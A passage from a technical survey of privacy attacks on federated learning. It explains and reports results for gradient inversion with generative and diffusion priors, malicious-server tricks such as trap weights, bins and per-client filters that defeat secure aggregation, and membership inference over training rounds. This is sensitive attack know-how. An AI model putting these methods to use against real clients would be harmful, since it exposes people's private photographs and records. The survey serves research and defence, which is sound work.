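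The largest new source of information was batch normalisation. Many image networks rescale their internal activations using the mean and variance over the current batch, and in some systems clients send these statistics to the server along with the gradient. Yin and colleagues penalised invented batches whose statistics differed from the client's at any layer:

R(x) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x) − μₗ‖₂ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ(x) − σ²ₗ‖₂

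Here μₗ and σ²ₗ are the client's mean and variance at layer l, and μₗ(x) and σ²ₗ(x) are those of the invented images.

Finally, Yin and colleagues dealt with objects that appeared in the wrong place. Convolutional networks respond in much the same way wherever an object is, so searches that start from different noise put it in different positions. The researchers ran eight searches together, aligned and averaged the results, and penalised each search for differing from the average.

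The table shows how the scores changed for a batch of eight as they added each part.

| What the attack uses | PSNR (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, the starting point | 9.96 | 1.351 |
| Gradient matching alone | 10.75 | 0.919 |
| + smoothness and batch statistics | 12.06 | 0.655 |
| + agreement with a plain average of the eight searches | 12.26 | 0.578 |
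| + agreement with an aligned average | 12.93 | 0.484 |

In Yin and colleagues' experiments, about 28% of reconstructions at a batch size of 48 were closer to their true original than to any other image in the dataset. The share nearly doubled among images chosen because their gradients were the largest in their class. This is a serious leak, since random guessing would almost never pick the right photograph out of so many. But the results do not fully support the paper's conclusion that an attacker could recover all the individual images with high fidelity, and the final score was only three decibels above noise.

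The attack also depends heavily on the client sending its batch statistics. When the attacker had only the average statistics stored in the model, PSNR fell to 11.24, below the 11.70 of Geiping's attack, though LPIPS was still better (0.633 against 0.749). A client can therefore remove much of the attack's advantage by withholding its batch statistics.

### Trained generators as priors

Smoothness describes natural images only loosely, since a blank square is smoother than any photograph. An image generator that has learned from millions of real pictures is a much more specific prior. It turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The attacker searches for the code z whose image G(z) gives the right gradient, instead of searching for the pixels directly:

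minimise over z: D(∇W(G(z), y), ∇W) + λ · R(z)

Searching over a generator's input codes instead of pixel values leaves fewer values to find. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, while one common type of generator makes such images from a code of 100 numbers. The generator also rarely produces noise or meaningless patterns, so the search mostly avoids them.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, tested this on batches of four ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and an untrained ResNet-18. Geiping's attack scored a PSNR of 13.78, and searching for codes alone raised this only to 14.27. The search quickly found a plausible picture and then stopped improving, because the generator could not produce the exact photograph. They therefore added a stage that keeps the code and adjusts the generator's parameters separately for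 each image. This raised PSNR to 15.58, about the same as adding the client's batch statistics to Geiping's attack (15.52). Using both the generator and the batch statistics gave 16.31. With the generator, a batch of 32 was about as easy to attack as a batch of four without it.

An attacker who adjusts the generator before the latent codes, or at the same time, loses the benefit of the smaller search. Adjusting the generator also takes a lot of computing resources, because every image needs its own copy of it. The attack in *GIFD* (2023) avoids these copies by searching the generator's inner layers after the latent codes, which also lets it produce images that no code would give.

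A generator can also fill in information that a defence has removed. In *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) let clients add noise, clip their gradients, or set 90% of the entries to zero before sending them. The attacker estimates what the client did, for instance by counting the zeros, and applies the same change to the gradients of the generated images before comparing them with the client's. The tests used single images and an untrained ResNet-18. Under added noise, the attack reached a PSNR of 11.08 decibels on small celebrity portraits, against 3.12 for Geiping's. On ImageNet it improved PSNR only slightly (5.71 against 5.11) but LPIPS more clearly (0.59 against 0.87), which suggests that the images looked more natural without being much closer to the original pixel by pixel. Against clipping alone, Geiping's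 attack had the better PSNR, because clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction.

### Plausible pictures of the wrong thing

Li and colleagues acknowledged that, under these defences, their attack did not reproduce the face of the person in the photograph. The reconstructed image showed a different person with the same gender, hairstyle, hair colour, skin colour and pose, against a background of the same colour.

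This happens because the search can return only pictures that the generator can produce, and it chooses the one whose gradient fits best. A classifier's gradient carries a good deal of information about the image's class and less about details that do not affect the classification, so the generator supplies those details from its own training. In one of Li's examples, the client's photograph showed a Bernese mountain dog with a person, and the reconstruction left out the person. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes reconstructions of clock photographs that have the right outline but show the wrong time.

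Li and colleagues mapped the objective around a solution and found that the image with the lowest gradient distance was not the one most similar to the original. An attacker without the original cannot check which parts of a sharp reconstruction come from the gradient and which come from the generator. A blurry image from a pixel search can therefore be better evidence about the client's data than a convincing one from a generator.

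The prior also has to suit the data. Li's portrait generator was trained on 162,000 photographs from the same celebrity collection as the victims' pictures, though not on those pictures. When Jeon and colleagues attacked faces with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, searching for codes failed completely. They also showed that an attacker without suitable pictures could train a generator from the gradients. Using four rounds of gradients from 200 clients, they built one for small face images that gave better reconstructions than the mismatched generator.

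### Diffusion models

From 2024, researchers increasingly used diffusion models as priors. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from images, and it generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps. At each step, the attacker can adjust the unfinished image so that its gradient better matches the client's.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, used this kind of guidance against clients that add Gaussian noise to their gradients. They did not assume that the attacker knows what kind of images the client holds, and reported better reconstructions than earlier attacks under the same noise. *GUIDE* (2025) instead uses the diffusion model to clean up the output of another gradient inversion attack, so it can be combined with existing methods.

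The clients may also be training a diffusion model themselves, in which case the server already has a generator that is learning from their data. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models*, first searched for the image among those this generator could produce and then adjusted individual pixels. The attack is harder because the gradient also depends on the random noise and random step number that each client draws for every training image. Huang and colleagues still reported high-quality reconstructions of high-resolution images.

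These models can still invent detail, and some researchers have accepted this. The attack in *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) is designed to produce images that represent the user's data as a whole, rather than to recover individual records from large batches. This goal is closer to that of the GAN attacks of 2017 and 2018 than to the exact recovery that Zhu and colleagues sought. The attack can still do harm when all of a client's photographs show the same person.

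### Why the search gets harder

The number of unknowns grows with batch size and resolution. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, and a batch of 48 has more than seven million. Du and colleagues proved that when a batch has more values than the model has parameters, some other batch gives the same gradient, so matching gradients cannot distinguish the two. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so it reaches this limit at about 170 such photographs. In practice, attacks fail at much smaller batch sizes, partly because many of the gradient's entries add little new information. Different inputs can also share a gradient below the limit.

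Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the product of the batch size and the number of values per image. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies that part of the bound by seven, as much as making the batch 49 times larger. The proof assumes that the objective has a single minimum and curves towards it everywhere. Li and colleagues found several local minima in their own objective, so the bound explains the trend better than it predicts the error.

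Images are also harder to reconstruct when others in the batch have the same label, because their gradients are similar and it is hard to work out what each image contributed. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the cosine similarity between one image's gradient and its batch's gradient was −0.03 when no other image had the same label, and 0.95 when four images shared it.

Better generators only partly offset the effect of averaging. In November 2026, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* described an improved version of Jeon's attack for image models that clients fine-tune through small added matrices. The improved version raised PSNR from 12.10 to 20.97 for batches of four, but the gains were smaller for batches of 16 and 32.

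Training also makes the attack harder. Gradients shrink as the model improves, which cosine distance accounts for, but Guo and colleagues found that the gradients of different images also become more alike, so their directions distinguish the images less well. The results from Zhu, Jeon and Li all came from untrained networks, which clients have only at the start of training.

Yin and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since networks with better features leaked more. At a batch size of eight, PSNR was 12.93 for their best ResNet-50, 11.77 for a standard one and 10.73 for a ResNet-18. But all three networks had finished training, so the comparison does not show how leakage changes during training. Their attack also used batch statistics, which reveal more about the images when the network has learned to recognise more in them.

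Local steps add a different difficulty, because each step's gradient comes from a slightly different model that the server never sees. The attacker can run the same number of local steps on the invented images and compare the total change with the client's. To do this, the attacker needs to know the learning rate and the number of steps and, when the client divides its data into batches, must guess which images went into which step.

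Geiping and colleagues found that 100 local steps on a single image did not reduce the quality of the reconstruction. But their learning rate was only 0.0001, so the model probably changed so little that every step gave nearly the same gradient. At a learning rate of 0.1 the attack failed, but they noted that training would have failed too. Du and colleagues tried to reconstruct eight CIFAR-100 images by treating the whole update as one gradient, and the results got much worse with more local steps. LPIPS rose from 0.005 after one step to 0.117 after four and 0.227 after eight, and they considered images above 0.1 nearly unrecognisable. Under FedAvg, a client can take hundreds of steps over hundreds of images before it sends one update.

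## Recovering data by solving equations, and servers that alter the model, 2021 to 2026

Gradient matching usually recovers only an approximation of a client's data. An analytic attack solves equations for the data, as when the server's operator divided one gradient by another to recover a patient's three measurements. It can return exact copies without a prior, and it works on tables of numbers as well as photographs. The attack is limited because clients average their gradients over several records.

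### Why a second record spoils the division

Suppose the patient's record, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), shares a batch with a second record, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The neuron's bias gradient is −0.4 for the first record and 0.2 for the second, so the gradients of its weight row are (−0.08, −0.20, −0.36) and (0.12, 0.02, 0.06). The server receives only the sums, which are (0.04, −0.18, −0.30) for the weight row and −0.2 for the bias. Dividing one by the other gives (−0.2, 0.9, 1.5), which is neither record. (Averages would halve both sums and give the same answer.)

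The result is twice the first record minus the second. Each record's weight in the mixture is its share of the summed bias gradient, here −0.4 / −0.2 = 2 and 0.2 / −0.2 = −1. Bouros and Liavas (2026) point out in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that these weights always add up to one. Some can be negative, which is why the mixture contains −0.2 and 1.5 although every real measurement lies between 0 and 1.

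ReLU sometimes prevents the mixing. A record that does not activate a neuron contributes nothing to that neuron's gradients, so if only one record in the batch activates it, the division returns that record exactly, however large the batch is. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, found that this often happens by accident. They tested batches of 100 on a network whose first layer was fully connected, with 1,000 neurons and ordinary random weights. A passive server recovered 21.8% of ImageNet photographs and 25.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs without error, but only 5.0% of handwritten digits. For film reviews, the share fell from 90.0% in batches of 20 to 12.8% in batches of 200.

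### Sorting records into bins

A malicious server can cause this isolation deliberately. In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) insert a fully connected layer at the front of the network. All its neurons measure the same quantity, such as an image's average brightness, but each has a different bias and so a different threshold. Each pair of neighbouring thresholds defines a bin.

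The two records above have averages of 0.53 and 0.33. Suppose neuron A fires when the average exceeds 0.3 and neuron B when it exceeds 0.4. Both records activate A, but only the first activates B. The server subtracts B's gradients from A's:

| | Weight-row gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | (0.04, −0.18, −0.30) | −0.2 |
| Neuron B | (−0.08, −0.20, −0.36) | −0.4 |
| A minus B | (0.12, 0.02, 0.06) | 0.2 |

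Dividing the entries in the last row gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the second record. The subtraction removes the first record completely only if that record's bias gradient is the same at both neurons. The server can ensure this by giving the two neurons identical outgoing weights.

The server places the thresholds so that each bin should catch an equal share of the data. It needs to know only how brightness is distributed, which it can estimate from a few similar images. If two images land in the same bin, the server recovers a mixture of them. Fowl and colleagues calculated that with 156 bins the server can expect to recover more than half of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs perfectly. Repeated labels, which defeat many gradient-matching attacks, do not affect this one.

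In this basic form the layer is large, because each bin needs one weight per input value. For 224 × 224 colour photographs, 156 bins take about 23 million weights, almost as many as a ResNet-50. For very large batches, Fowl and colleagues therefore also describe a "one-shot" version that uses a single narrow bin to try to catch one image. If the bin catches one image in 4,096 on average, it will contain exactly one image from a batch of 4,096 about 37% of the time.

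### Making neurons fire rarely

Boenisch and colleagues argued that a layer of identical weight rows is easy to notice. They proposed trap weights, which are set so that few records activate each neuron in a fully connected layer. The server makes a random half of each row's weights negative. It fills the other half with the absolute values of those weights, shuffled and multiplied by a factor s slightly below one. When inputs lie between 0 and 1, the negative weights usually outweigh the positive ones, so most records don't activate the neuron. On ImageNet, trap weights raised the share of active neurons that isolate a single record from 4.4% to 51.4%.

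The table shows the share of records that the server recovered exactly from batches of 100, using 1,000 neurons.

| Data | Ordinary random weights | Trap weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.0% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 25.5% | 54.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.8% | 45.7% |
| Film reviews | 25.4% | 65.4% |

The server recovers a larger share of the data when the layer is wider or the batch is smaller. With a layer of 3,000 neurons, it recovered 64.0% of ImageNet photographs from batches of 20 and 40.4% from batches of 200.

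The server has to choose s carefully. On ImageNet, recovery was 45.7% at s = 0.99, but only 4.9% at 0.98, where most neurons never fired, and 5.5% at 0.995, where most neurons fired for several images. The best value also differs between datasets, so Boenisch and colleagues assume that the server has a small sample of similar data. A server without such a sample can send an ordinary model in the first round and tune s on the records that leak by accident.

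The attack also works under FedAvg on fully connected networks. If only one record activates a neuron, each local step changes that neuron's weights by a multiple of that record, so the total change is also a multiple of it. Boenisch and colleagues tested the attack on clients that held five batches of ten CIFAR-10 photographs. The server recovered 58.4% of the photographs after one pass over the data and 62.0% after five.

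### Magnifying one record

A server can also make one record dominate the gradient of a mixed batch, as Wen, Geiping and colleagues proposed in 2022. As Boenisch and colleagues describe it, the server alters the classifier's last layer so that the target's contribution grows and the others shrink, until the averaged gradient is close to that of a single record. The server can then apply gradient matching as if the batch size were one.

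This attack does not require a fully connected layer at the front, and batch size hardly matters. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran it on ImageNet in *ARES* and measured a PSNR of 12.71 decibels for batches of 32 and 12.49 for batches of 256. But the attack recovers only one image per batch, and only approximately. It may also need many updates from the same client, which a phone may not provide.

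### Attacking convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, bins and trap weights recover only the input to the fully connected layer, which is a summary of the image. Boenisch and colleagues therefore made the convolutional layers copy their input unchanged, using filters with a one at the centre and zeros everywhere else.

The copies degrade under FedAvg because local training changes the zeros. The distance between original and recovered ImageNet photographs rose from 0.0014 after one local pass to about 139 after two. The method also assumes that pixel values are never negative. Many systems rescale images to have a mean of zero, and ReLU then erases roughly half of the signal.

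Gong and colleagues overcome the loss by treating recovery as a problem in compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than it has values. The server gives the first convolutional layer random weights, so that its outputs are random combinations of pixels, and makes the later layers pass these through. It sorts the records into bins at the fully connected layer and recovers each record's activations h, the numbers that enter that layer. Then it solves

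minimise over α: ‖α‖₁ + ‖h − μ(WΨα + b)‖₂

Here W and b are the weights and biases of the first layer, and μ is a constant that approximates the effect of ReLU. Ψ turns a list of frequency components, α, into an image. Most natural images need only a few components. The term ‖α‖₁ is the sum of the components' absolute values, so the search favours an image that fits the activations and has few components.

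In a four-layer convolutional network, this recovered ImageNet images almost exactly from batches of 32, with a PSNR of 104.89. For batches of 256, the PSNR was 41.61. Fowl's bins, combined with pass-through filters, reached 16.58 and 14.86. The two methods isolated similar numbers of records, so nearly all the gain came from turning activations back into images. Gong and colleagues also calculated that a second fully connected layer could separate records still mixed after the first, and that two layers of 1,024 neurons should separate more than 80% of a batch of 384.

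### What secure aggregation prevents

Under secure aggregation, the server sees only a sum that resembles the gradient of one very large batch, which weakens attacks that depend on isolating records. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 batches of 100 digits each, the share of digits that trap weights recovered fell from 54.0% to 2%. In the survey *Dealing Doubt*, Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024) conclude that secure aggregation generally protects against honest-but-curious servers but not malicious ones.

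Fowl's bins work on a sum of updates as they do on a batch, provided there are enough bins, but the server does not learn which client a recovered photograph came from. *LOKI* (2023) removes that remaining protection by sending each client different convolutional filters. Gong and colleagues explain that each client receives a few working filters of its own, perhaps three, and that all its other filters are zero. The fully connected layer has separate weights for each filter's output, so client 1's data affect the weight gradients attached to client 1's filters, where every other client sends zeros. Adding the updates therefore does not mix the clients' data, and the position of a recovered record in the sum shows which client it came from.

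This was the first attack on several clients at once under both FedAvg and secure aggregation, and it recovered 76–86% of all records in a single round. Gong and colleagues combined the same technique with their own method. With ten clients and 320 records in total, the average PSNR was 53.7, and with 640 records it was 51.9.

A server can also single out one client. In Pasquini and colleagues' attack, it sends different parameters to different clients so that it can learn the target's individual update from the sum of their updates. Boenisch and colleagues suggest also sending the target trap weights. Pasquini and colleagues' attack and *LOKI* both depend on clients not comparing the models they receive.

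Shi and colleagues describe another way round secure aggregation, which uses information that the system collects about its devices. If the server knows how often each client took part over many rounds, it can write the sums as

G_sums = P · G_clients

where each row of G_sums is one round's total, each row of G_clients is one client's update, and P is a table of zeros and ones showing who took part in which round. The participation counts narrow down P, and P then reveals the individual updates. This attack, published in 2021, does not require the server to change the model.

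### How visible the changes are

An extra layer at the front of the network is the easiest change to spot, because clients usually agree on the architecture beforehand. If the network already begins with a large fully connected layer, Fowl's server needs to change only the parameters. Fowl and colleagues argued that even a person inspecting the parameters would struggle to find the bins, since the server can shuffle the neurons and add random rows as decoys. But many rows are still identical after shuffling, and a short program could find them. The same check would expose the attack by Gong and colleagues, which keeps the architecture but gives every neuron in the fully connected layer the same weights. Wen's attack leaves many zeros in the last layer.

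Trap weights are harder to see. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the best s is 0.95 or 0.99, a histogram of the altered weights looks almost the same as one of ordinary random weights. For handwritten digits, where s is 0.7, the difference is plain. A client could detect trap weights more reliably by checking whether every positive weight in a row is exactly s times the size of one of the row's negative weights.

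The server can reduce the risk of detection by sending the altered model to a few clients in a few rounds and the normal model to everyone else. Training then continues, and most clients never have anything to detect. Boenisch and colleagues found that the attack required only small changes to the code of TensorFlow Federated, a standard open-source library, though this does not show whether a real operator would take the risk.

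### Exact recovery without altering the model

In 2021, Fowl and colleagues wrote that analytic recovery from an unaltered model works only for a single record, because a batch yields only an average. But Boenisch and colleagues found that such a model can accidentally leak some records from a batch, and later passive attacks recovered whole batches exactly by using all the neurons together.

R-GAP (2021), an early example of this work, reconstructs an input by working through the network one layer at a time, from the output back to the image. This lets it handle convolutional layers. It can recover a single record exactly, but from a batch it recovers at best the average of the records.

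The Cocktail Party attack (2023), named after the problem of following one voice in a noisy room, tries to separate the individual records in a batch. Each neuron's weight gradient is a different mixture of the same records, much as several microphones pick up different mixtures of the same speakers. The attack uses independent component analysis to find the combinations of these mixtures that are statistically most independent of each other, which should be the original records. It needs a fully connected layer with at least as many useful neurons as records. In a convolutional network, it recovers the activations entering that layer, and a second step has to turn them into images.

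The Cocktail Party attack's reconstructions are approximate. Bouros and Liavas reran the attack on a fully connected network with 512 neurons in each hidden layer. On small ImageNet photographs, its LPIPS score (lower is better) was 0.156 for batches of 16 and 0.387 for batches of 256, compared with 0.469 and 0.739 for Geiping's gradient matching. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks were almost equally poor at a batch size of 256 (0.577 and 0.597). Bouros and Liavas then modified gradient matching to require that the records be consistent with the mixtures, whose weights add up to one, at every layer. This gave better images than the Cocktail Party attack on CIFAR-10 at batch sizes up to 128, but not at 256.

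SPEAR (2024) was, according to its authors, the first algorithm to reconstruct whole batches exactly in the honest-but-curious setting. It uses the fact that the gradient of the first layer's weights is a product of two smaller tables:

G = D · X

G has one row per neuron and one column per input value. X contains the records, one per row, and D contains each record's bias gradient at each neuron. For a batch of B records, the rank of G (the number of rows that are not combinations of the others) is at most B, so the server can often read off the batch size. It can also split G into two tables of the right shape. But it can do this in infinitely many ways, because for any invertible B × B matrix M,

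D · X = (D · M) · (M⁻¹ · X)

ReLU puts a zero in D wherever a record fails to activate a neuron, and a wrong M almost always replaces those zeros with other numbers. SPEAR therefore searches for the M that leaves many zeros in D.

SPEAR and its 2025 successor, SPEAR++, require a fully connected layer with ReLU and a batch smaller than the number of input values. SPEAR handled about 25 ImageNet-sized images. SPEAR++ handled about 65 with a layer of 1,000 neurons but failed at 150. With the limits that other published tests report, SPEAR++ reached batches of up to 200.

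### Peeling a batch apart

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered data from larger batches at the same layer width with a method based on erasure codes. These codes let a receiver rebuild a file when some of the transmitted pieces go missing. In a Luby transform code, each piece combines a random subset of the file's blocks. The receiver starts with a piece that contains only one block, removes that block from all the other pieces, and looks for pieces that now contain only one.

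In the attack, the records are the blocks and the neurons are the pieces. The server proceeds as follows:

1. It divides every weight row's gradient by the corresponding bias gradient, which gives one candidate record per neuron.
2. It runs each candidate through its own copy of the model with every possible label, and compares the bias gradients this would produce with those it observed. For a real record with the right label they match exactly, while a mixture does not fit any label.
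3. It calculates what the confirmed records contributed to the gradient and subtracts it.
4. It returns to step 1, because neurons that two records had activated may now contain only one.

In the two-record example, the server recovers the first record from neuron B, then subtracts that record's contribution from neuron A to get the second. The neurons do not need identical weights, because the server can calculate a known record's contribution at any neuron.

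The next table gives the share of each batch that a passive server recovered from a single FedSGD update. The network had two layers, the first with 1,000 neurons.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| House numbers | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Clothing images | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
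| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| Phone motion sensors | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The ImageNet results are much better than the 21.8% that Boenisch's passive server recovered from batches of 100. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi summarise the passive results as 94–100% on image benchmarks at batch sizes up to 128, but at 128 only ImageNet and CIFAR-100 reach that range. They also say the attack works on an honestly trained network, although their passive tests used freshly initialised weights. Training may not offer much protection, though, because in Boenisch's experiments the share of CIFAR-10 photographs that leaked passively rose from 23.2% to 26.7% over 30 passes through the data.

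Recovery drops sharply as the batch size rises from 128 to 256 because the cascade stops when no neuron contains exactly one unknown record. In one batch of 256, five passes recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 records, 61 in total, before the process stopped. The attack recovered unusual records first, such as dark photographs, because they activate neurons that rarely fire, so people whose records differ most from everyone else's are the most exposed.

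A malicious server can keep the cascade going by adjusting the first layer's biases so that each neuron fires for a suitable number of records. With one batch of similar data to set the biases, the attack recovered 98.7% of CIFAR-10 batches of 350 and complete motion-sensor batches of 512. Without such data, it still recovered 98.0% of ImageNet batches of 300, but only 11.0% of motion-sensor batches of 300.

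The attack works only if the network begins with a fully connected ReLU layer and uses cross-entropy loss, and the client sends the gradient of a single step. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg and networks that begin with convolutional layers to future work. They computed in 64-bit arithmetic, and a client that rounds its gradients or adds noise to them would disturb both the test in step 2 and the subtraction.

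### Tables of numbers

Hospitals and banks often train models on tables, where each record has perhaps a few dozen columns. These records are harder to recover than photographs for two reasons.

One limit is geometric. A ReLU neuron divides the space of possible records with a flat boundary, so it can isolate a record only by separating it from all the others. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) proved that attacks based on isolated records can therefore recover only those at the corners of the batch. If every record had only one column, a neuron could isolate only the record with the largest or smallest value. In a batch of images with thousands of pixels, most records are corners, but when records have only a few columns, many are surrounded by others. Bins avoid the limit by using two parallel boundaries, and peeling avoids it by removing the outer records first.

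The attacker also needs to know which reconstructions are real. A person can often recognise a mixture of two photographs, but a mixture of two patients' records may look like the record of a third patient. If the bias gradients in the earlier example had been −0.4 and −0.2, the division would have given (0.33, 0.37, 0.70), which is a plausible record. In 2023, Vero and colleagues tried to solve this problem for a passive attack by running the same search 10 to 30 times and trusting the quarter of the columns on which the results agreed most. The method is slow and leaves the rest of each record uncertain.

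*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that certifies its own results. A malicious server sets the model's parameters but does not change its architecture. The server gives all the neurons in the first layer the same weights and different biases, as in Fowl's bins, and chooses the later layers' weights so that they respond to every record in the same linear way. It needs to know only the range of each column. After each round, it adds boundaries only inside the bins that contain records.

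To check whether a bin contains a single record, the server changes the last layer's weights between rounds, which changes each record's bias gradient, and compares the bin's gradients. Suppose a bin contains only the record (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). Its weight-row gradient will then be a multiple of that record in both rounds. If the bin contains both example records, the first round might give (0.04, −0.18, −0.30). The next round, with bias gradients of −0.3 and 0.3, would give (0.12, −0.12, −0.18), which is not a multiple of the first. In the general test, the server checks whether a bin's old gradient is a combination of the new gradients of its parts. Diana and colleagues proved that if the records in the bin are linearly independent and the bin passes this test, then with probability 1 each part contains at most one record.

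The researchers tested the attack on 2,048 Californian census records, using a three-layer network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer. In each round, the client sent one gradient computed over all its records. The attack recovered every record in 11 rounds, and one more round certified them all. It also recovered each person's income, which the model was learning to predict. The attack from *Cutting Through Privacy* took 20 rounds, even when the researchers gave it the smallest distance between any two records, which a real attacker would not know. After four rounds it had found nearly 1,000 true records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart.

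Because of rounding errors, neither attack recovered all of the motion-sensor data. The new attack also needs about a dozen rounds, so it works only against clients that take part repeatedly, as hospitals and banks do.

Local training weakens both the recovery and the certificate, because the boundaries move with every step. Diana and colleagues ran the attack for 30 rounds of FedAvg on a client that held 1,024 census records. When the client made one pass over its data in batches of 512, the attack recovered about 804 true records and reported 182 false ones. With five passes in batches of 128, it recovered about 259 true records and reported 27 false ones. The learning rate was only 0.0001, so the model changed very little at each step.

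## Membership inference over many training rounds, 2020 to 2026

In federated learning, an attacker can see many versions of the model, and the server also sees each client's own updates. Nasr and colleagues used both in a 2018 attack, but it required known members of the victim's data and heavy computation. Zari, Xu and Neglia (2021), in *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning*, calculated that attacking one AlexNet this way required 100,000 gradients, which took at least an hour and a half to compute on a consumer graphics card. Most later work has tried to avoid the need for known members, heavy computation, or both.

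### Subtracting a record's gradient

*Effective Passive Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning Against Overparameterized Models* (Li, Li and Ribeiro, 2023) proposed a test that needs no private records and uses only one client's exchanges with the server. The test relies on the observation that once a network with far more parameters than it needs generalises well, the gradients of different records behave like independent random vectors with no preferred direction. In a space with millions of dimensions, two such vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so their dot product is close to zero.

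Suppose a client's update u is the sum of the gradients of its n records, u = g₁ + … + gₙ. The attacker computes the gradient g of a candidate record and subtracts it from the update. The squared length of the remainder is

‖u − g‖² = ‖u‖² − 2(u · g) + ‖g‖²

If the client did not train on the candidate, g is nearly perpendicular to every term in u. Then u · g is about zero, and the remainder is longer than the update by ‖g‖². If the client did train on it, u contains g itself, so u · g is about ‖g‖² and the remainder is shorter by the same amount. The attacker therefore labels the record a member when

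‖u‖² − ‖u − g‖² > 0

A client might have two records whose gradients are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Its update is their sum, (3, 2, 0), with a squared length of 13. Subtracting the first record's gradient leaves (0, 2, 0), with a squared length of 4. Subtracting the gradient of an outsider's record, such as (0, 0, 1), leaves (3, 2, −1), with a squared length of 14.

In real training a client averages its gradients and multiplies them by a learning rate, so the update contains only a small fraction of each record's gradient. An attacker has to scale the update up before subtracting. The cosine version of the test avoids this because, like Geiping's attack, it compares only directions:

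cos(u, g) = (u · g) / (‖u‖ ‖g‖) ≥ γ

The attacker sets the threshold γ using records it knows are non-members. If it has an image without its label, it can try every possible label.

The same assumption shows why large networks leak more. If all n gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a member's cosine is 1/√n, while a non-member's is zero, give or take about 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters. For a client with 5,000 records and a network with 11 million parameters, the member's cosine is 0.014 and the random variation is about 0.0003. Real gradients fit the assumption less well, especially those of records in the same class. But Li, Li and Ribeiro found that their attacks grew stronger when they gave the same type of network more excess parameters. The assumption may fit some stages of training better than others, since Guo and colleagues, studying reconstruction, found that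 gradients of different images become more alike as training proceeds.

In *FedMIA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran these tests on ten clients that trained AlexNet on CIFAR-100 for 300 rounds. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the subtraction test found 20.5% of members and the cosine test found 7.3%. Averaging the cosine over the rounds raised the cosine test's detection rate to 54.7%, so repeated observation makes the weak signal from one update much stronger.

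### Following a record through training

Zari and colleagues based their attack on predictions instead of gradients. In each observed round, the attacker notes the probability that the client's model gives to a record's true label. These probabilities tend to change differently over the rounds for members and non-members, so a small time-series neural network can learn to tell the two apart. The attacker stores one number per round for each record, whereas Nasr's attack needed gradients and the outputs of whole layers. Against AlexNet, this cut the size of the attack model from 1,053 megabytes to about 1 megabyte, and the number of arithmetic operations by a factor of about 200,000.

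On CIFAR-100, the more efficient attack was also more accurate than Nasr's passive server attack, at 89.5% against 85.1% for AlexNet and 84.2% against 79.2% for DenseNet. It was still more accurate when the attacker saw only rounds from the first 25 (64.0% against 57.4%). On purchase histories it was much less accurate than Nasr's, at 60.1% against 72.4%, and watching 30 rounds instead of five raised its accuracy only to 62.3%. For those data, the gradients evidently contain information about membership that the model's confidence does not.

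Zari and colleagues also noted that the image models had overfitted so badly that a real operator might have stopped training earlier. Their attack still learns from known members, but only 2,000 of them. It can work without the records' labels by tracking how evenly the model spreads its probability across the classes, but this lowered the attack's accuracy from 87.9% to 78.6% in a test over the last ten rounds.

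CS-MIA, which Gu, Bai and Xu published in 2022, also uses a series of confidence scores. Under cross-entropy, the loss on a record is minus the logarithm of the probability given to its true label, so a series of losses contains the same information as a series of these probabilities. In *A Data-Free Membership Inference Attack on Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, Lee, Bowman and colleagues (2026) explain that the server makes up for its lack of known members by fine-tuning the shared model on its own data and submitting the result as if it were another client. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, an attack using a series of losses identified 25.3% of AlexNet's members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while a threshold on the loss of a single model identified 0.18%.

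Other attacks use only part of the model. The survey by Bai and colleagues lists a 2023 attack by Zhang and colleagues that tracks the bias parameters. There are far fewer of these than weights, because a fully connected layer has only one bias per neuron. *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning* (Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez, 2025) presents an attack that uses the last layer's gradients over several rounds. The attacker trains it on shadow models, so they need data similar to the client's but not the client's own records.

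### Using the other clients as a reference

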